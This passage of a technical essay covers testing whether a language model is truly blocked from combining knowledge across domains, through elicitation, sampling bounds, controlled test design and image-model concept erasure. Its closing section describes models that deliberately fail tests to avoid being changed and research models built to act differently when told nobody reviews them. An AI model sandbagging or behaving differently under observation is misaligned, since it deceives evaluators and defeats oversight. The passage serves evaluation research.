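Suppose we train two assistants on 100 questions that combine calendars and bookings, and both finish with a loss of 0.2 bits per question. The first has a loss of 3 bits on each of the first five questions and 0.2 bits on each of the rest. Its losses add up to 15 + 19 = 34 bits, so its excess description length is 34 − (100 × 0.2) = 14 bits. The second improves steadily from 3 bits to 0.2, so its losses add up to 160 bits and its excess description length is 140 bits. The first assistant probably already had the ability and needed only a few examples to start using it.

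*Bits That Count* applied the measure to real models and found that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one. A single example was sometimes enough to bring out an ability. An earlier paper by Donoway and others, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), instead counted how many parameters had to be trained. Training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands could recover 95%.

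To judge a composition block by this measure, we would need a comparison model that knows both domains but never learned to combine them. If the blocked model needs 14 bits to gain the ability and the comparison model needs 140, the block only suppresses the ability. If both need about 140, undoing the block is as hard as teaching the ability from scratch. Part of the early improvement may come from learning the answer format, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer.

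Elicitation can also fail to reveal an ability that a model has. Researchers have studied this with *password-locked* models, which they train to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), fine-tuning on four good demonstrations worked nearly as well as fine-tuning on 512, and good demonstrations restored almost the full ability on every task but one. Demonstrations written by a weaker model restored only part of the ability. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues compared several techniques on such models. Fine-tuning worked best, and steering the models' internal activity was not effective.

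### Counting the combinations

A provider with 20 domains has 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs to consider, and 1,140 triples. Suppose evaluators ask n independent questions and the block holds every time. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p ≈ 3 / n

If a model answers 300 questions without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 1%, and after 3,000 it is probably below 0.1%. But these limits apply only to the average rate over the mix of questions used. If evaluators spread 3,000 questions evenly over 190 pairs of domains, each pair gets about 16, which is only enough to show that the failure rate for that pair is probably below about 17%.

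| Claim, given no failures | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| The average failure rate over all pairs is below 1% | 300 |
| Each pair is below 1%, taking the pairs one at a time | 57,000 |
| Each pair and each triple is below 1%, taken one at a time | 399,000 |
| All 190 pairs are below 1%, with 95% confidence in the whole statement | About 156,000 |

The last row needs more questions than the second because when many pairs are tested, some are likely to pass by chance. If each of the 190 pairs really failed 1% of the time, about nine would still get through 300 questions without a failure.

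A computer could generate and mark that many harmless questions. Fine-tuning is harder to repeat for every pair. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* notes that prompting is convenient partly because developers can evaluate many abilities with one model, trained to be helpful without refusing. Evaluators might therefore fine-tune on a few pairs and use only prompting for the rest, which would leave most pairs with the weaker test.

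### Combinations that escape the bound

The 3/n bound applies only if future questions resemble the ones in the test, and an attacker has no reason to choose such questions. If two domains contain 1,000 facts each, there are a million ways to pair a fact from one with a fact from the other. If only one of those pairs is sensitive, 300 random questions have a 0.03% chance of including it, so the block could fail on that pair every time and the evaluators would almost certainly miss it.

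Donoway and colleagues describe the same effect in general terms. If a model learns a rule that lowers its loss by Δ on a fraction π of cases, its average loss falls by only π × Δ. A complete failure on a very rare combination therefore barely changes the average.

Attackers can also keep trying. With a failure rate of 0.1% per question, someone who asks 1,000 independent questions has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Evaluators who count a thousand rewordings of one question as a thousand independent tests make the bound on the failure rate look tighter than it is.

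A larger sample doesn't help with a combination that nobody thought to include. The combination might depend on a scientific result published next year, or on a subject that the provider never listed as a domain. Searching for failures is better than sampling at random, but it still finds only failures within the search's reach. For example, one group found no sign in its test prompts that the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B would claim to have run code when it hadn't, while another group's large automated search found prompts that made it do so.

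### Testing a composition block directly

Someone could test a block using harmless subjects, such as the office assistant's calendars (domain A), the restaurant's bookings (B) and train timetables (C). The test would compare the blocked model with one trained the same way but without the block. The rest of their training has to match closely, because *Composition Collapse* (2026) found a 47-percentage-point gap in combining facts between two models that knew the individual facts equally well but had learned to reason in different ways.

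| What the question needs | Example |
|---|---|
| A alone | When is Ana free? |
| B alone | Who has the big table on Friday? |
| A and B | Who has the big table on the day when Ana is free? |
| A and C | Which train is cancelled on the day when Ana is free? |
| Two facts from A | Who else is free on the day when Ana is free? |

The last two rows are controls. They have the same number of steps as the A and B question and the same kind of middle item, a day of the week, so a model that fails only on A and B can't be failing because two-step questions are hard. The chains should also be short, because failure on a long chain would be weak evidence of a block. In *ImplicitHop*, when the prompt supplied every fact, the model Kimi joined 99% of three-step chains but only 29% of six-step chains.

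Evaluators would test the model on every question under five conditions: with an immediate answer, with a written chain of thought, with one of the two facts in the prompt, with both facts in the prompt, and after retraining on other questions that combine A and B. Comparing the results would distinguish a working block from something that only looks like one.

| | Working block | B removed | Poor at joining anything | Joining only suppressed |
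|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| B alone | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| A and B | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| A and C | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| A and B, after brief retraining | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

A block inside the network may well fail both when the model uses a chain of thought and when the facts are in the prompt, so the runs under those two conditions measure how widely the block works.

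### Scoring the test

Only questions whose separate facts the model knows can count. If it knows each fact 80% of the time, independently, about 64% of the questions are usable. The natural score is the *compositionality gap*, which *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines as the share of examples where a model gets each step right separately but the joined question wrong. Even ordinary models have such a gap, so the size of the block's effect is

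(rise in the gap on A and B, compared with the twin) − (rise in the gap on A and C, compared with the twin)

Suppose the twin's gap is 30% on both kinds of question, while the blocked model's is 80% on A and B and 35% on A and C. The blocked model's gap is then 50 points larger than the twin's on A and B and 5 points larger on A and C, so the block's effect is 50 − 5 = 45 percentage points. The 5 points measure how much the block harms combinations that it was meant to allow.

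The questions have to rule out lucky answers. If the restaurant has only one big booking all week, the model can name the right person without looking at Ana's calendar. To avoid this problem, *When Skills Fail to Compose* scores some of its tests only on items where the correct result differs from the original input and from the result of either step alone. Another check is to ask questions that pair a subject with the wrong relation. In *Atoms, Not Knowledge* (2026), a small model responded to 15% of such questions with the answers it had learned, so some apparent combinations could be accidental.

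*Atoms, Not Knowledge* also uses the wrong baseline. The model answered 26% of two-step questions correctly, about the product of its success rates on the separate steps, and the paper concludes that it wasn't combining facts. But a model that recalls each fact half the time and always combines the facts it recalls would score 25%, which is also the product of its two rates. Matching the product is therefore no evidence that a model fails to combine facts. Scoring only the questions where the model knows both facts avoids this problem.

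How well a model combines facts can also depend on how it learned them. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) compared methods of editing new facts into trained models. Depending on the method, the models answered from 18% to 71% of the two-step questions that used those facts. If a block seems to work on edited facts, the model might be failing to combine them because of the editing, so the test should also use facts learned in ordinary pre-training.

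No published study appears to have run this test on a language model, although researchers have carried out many of its parts separately, such as comparing written and immediate answers.

### Erasing combinations from image models

The closest experiments are on *diffusion models*, which make a picture from a written prompt by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. In *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025) tried to stop such a model from drawing children drinking wine while keeping its ability to draw children and wine separately.

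They first had language models list other combinations with the same meaning, such as boys drinking beer, and break each one into its separate concepts. They then fine-tuned the image model to move its output for the combination away from the original model's while keeping its output for each separate concept close to the original's. They trained it this way only on the early steps of removing noise, which determine the main contents of the picture.

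In one test, a score for how well pictures match their prompts fell from 33.1 to 22.4 for the erased combinations, but only from 31.4 to 29.8 for the separate concepts. When the team left out the step that breaks combinations into concepts, the score for the separate concepts fell to 25.0. To see whether the effect spread beyond the training examples, they fine-tuned the model on one combination per theme and had people judge pictures for 99 others. It produced far fewer unwanted pictures than models altered with five earlier methods.

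In *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026) erased up to four combinations at once from the same model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, with little loss on other prompts. They criticize the earlier method for preventing only accidental results in the scenarios that the language models happened to list. Their main tests against hostile prompts target a single concept, nudity, so those tests don't show how well the erasure of a combination resists such prompts.

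These results make a composition block look more feasible, since the model keeps both concepts while their combination is suppressed. But the user names both concepts in the prompt, and the model only has to draw them together. To work out Ana's party, a model has to reach a conclusion that the prompt doesn't mention. Nie and colleagues' main experiments also don't include retraining the model afterwards, so they don't show whether the ability was lost or only suppressed.

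Image models also show why a test needs indirect questions. According to *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026), a prompt that mentions a jockey, a saddle and a racetrack can still activate the concept of a horse after a method has suppressed the word "horse". Methods that prevent this make the model visibly worse at drawing donkeys and zebras.

### Three grades of assurance

Evaluators can support a claim about a block with a proof from the architecture, with causal ablation, or with behavioural tests.

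| | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proof from the architecture | No answer draws on both modules, whatever the question | The same knowledge elsewhere in the model, in the prompt or in another answer |
| Causal ablation | Disabling certain parts stops the joining in the cases tested | Other routes to the same answer |
| Behavioural testing | The model rarely joined the domains on questions like those in the test | Rare, hostile or unforeseen questions, and suppressed abilities |

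Of the three, only a proof covers every question, so it avoids the counting problem. It is also narrow, because showing that the shared core hasn't learned what is in the bookings module takes experiments.

Causal ablation provides evidence about where in a network an ability is located. *Where, What, and How to Forget* identifies the components that an ability depends on before changing the network, and reports that they form a restricted part of it. Such a claim needs a control with random components, like the random experts in the audit of Command A+. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) used such a control when restoring abilities that models were withholding. Intervening on chosen attention heads improved nearly every result, whereas intervening on the same number of random heads often made the models worse.

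A search for the parts of a model that contribute to an ability may find some and miss others. When Mansi and colleagues disabled the 14 neurons they had identified for "dog", the image model could still draw dogs. Disabling the 23 neurons identified for Van Gogh's style removed the style but also damaged unrelated pictures. A composition block could also miss a route, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

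Behavioural tests are the weakest of the three kinds of evidence that a model can't combine knowledge, but they are the only kind available to someone who can't inspect the model. They can also expose mistakes in the other two. If a model that supposedly can't combine calendars with bookings gave even one correct answer about Ana's party, that would show that the proof had overlooked something or that the ablation had missed a route.

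### Models that behave differently in a test

Behavioural tests also assume that a model acts the same way in the test as in use, which may not be true if the model detects signs that it is being tested. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that some models use information about their own training to avoid being changed. In a test of a composition block, such a model could deliberately fail the questions that join the two domains, and evaluators would record the block as fully effective. Adding questions wouldn't help, because the model would fail those deliberately too.

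In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) deliberately built models with a difference of this kind. One model, for example, warned users about clear dangers except when told in its instructions that nobody would review its answers. They tried ten prompting attacks, collecting 100 answers from each model per attack, and couldn't distinguish the altered models from normal ones.

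They then fine-tuned a small share of each model's parameters on blatant examples of the hidden behaviour, without the instruction that triggers it. When they trained 5% of the parameters, every altered model learned its hidden behaviour more readily than its normal counterpart did. The difference disappeared when they trained too few parameters for either model to learn the behaviour, or so many that both learned it easily. Evaluators could test a composition block in the same way, by training a small share of the parameters on questions that join A and B and comparing the result with that of the model that never learned to join them.

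The method requires evaluators to know which behaviour they are looking for, and Kane and colleagues haven't compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. Their models also responded to an explicit statement about oversight, which is a simpler case than a model inferring on its own that it is being monitored. How much this matters depends on the kind of block. If the block is a trained habit, the model's behaviour in a test may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. But a gate outside the model that never activates two modules together works the same way whether or not the model infers that it is being monitored.
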